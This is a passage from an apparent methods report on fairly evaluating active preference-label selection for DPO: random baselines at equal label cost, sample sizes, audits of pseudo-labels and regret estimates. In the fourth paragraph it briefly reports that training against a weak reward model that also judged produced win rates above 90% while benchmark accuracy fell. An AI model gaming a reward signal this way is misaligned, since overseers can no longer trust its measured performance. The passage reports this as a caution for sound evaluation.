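A trial should include a group that uses random selection at equal label cost. *CoAct* (2026) describes a good design, in which all methods share the same training procedure and differ only in how they select data. If the active method uses pseudo-labels, the random group should have them too. The cost per label may differ between groups. If actively chosen pairs take people 45 seconds each and random pairs take 30, the random group should get 50% more labels. The team should also count the extra computing time.

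Detecting a small difference takes many comparisons. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50%, the team needs about 4,900 independent comparisons. It should also repeat the training several times, since the results for gemma-2b varied widely between runs, and run the trial on the model it intends to use. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), two versions of the same small model, fine-tuned on different data, performed very differently after training on the same preference datasets. Labels selected for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, whereas a random sample doesn't depend on either model.

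Next, the team needs to audit the pairs that the learner didn't ask about, which would number about 30,000 in a run like ADPO's. Sending a random 500 of them to labellers adds only 1.6% to the number of labels and estimates how often the labellers agree with the model to within about 3.4 percentage points. At a threshold of 1.5, agreement should be at least 82%. A much lower rate means the model is overconfident and its pseudo-labels are less reliable than the threshold implies. The sample has to be random because checking only the least certain pairs would miss confident mistakes.

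An audit by ordinary labellers shows only how well the model predicts those labellers. To measure regret, the team needs trusted labels, for example from several specialists who check the facts and agree on a score for each candidate answer. These labels should not be used for training. Oh and colleagues show the need for a separate standard. When they used a weak reward model as both labeller and judge, win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

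The team can then estimate regret separately for rounds with and without questions. If a share $a$ of rounds has a question, the average regret per round is

$$a\,L_{\text{asked}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{silent}},$$

where each $L$ is the average difference in trusted score between the best candidate and the delivered one. With questions in 20% of rounds and losses of 0.10 and 0.03, this is 0.044 per round, or 440 over 10,000 rounds. A separate sample of rare, high-stakes prompts is also worthwhile, because an average can hide serious mistakes on them.

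If users see the answers while the team is collecting labels, the losses in rounds where the team asks for a label matter as much as the quality of the final model. The rules that worked best for DPO in the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues deliberately pair a strong answer with a weak one. This does no harm when paid labellers read both answers, but in a live service the user would also have to read the weak one.
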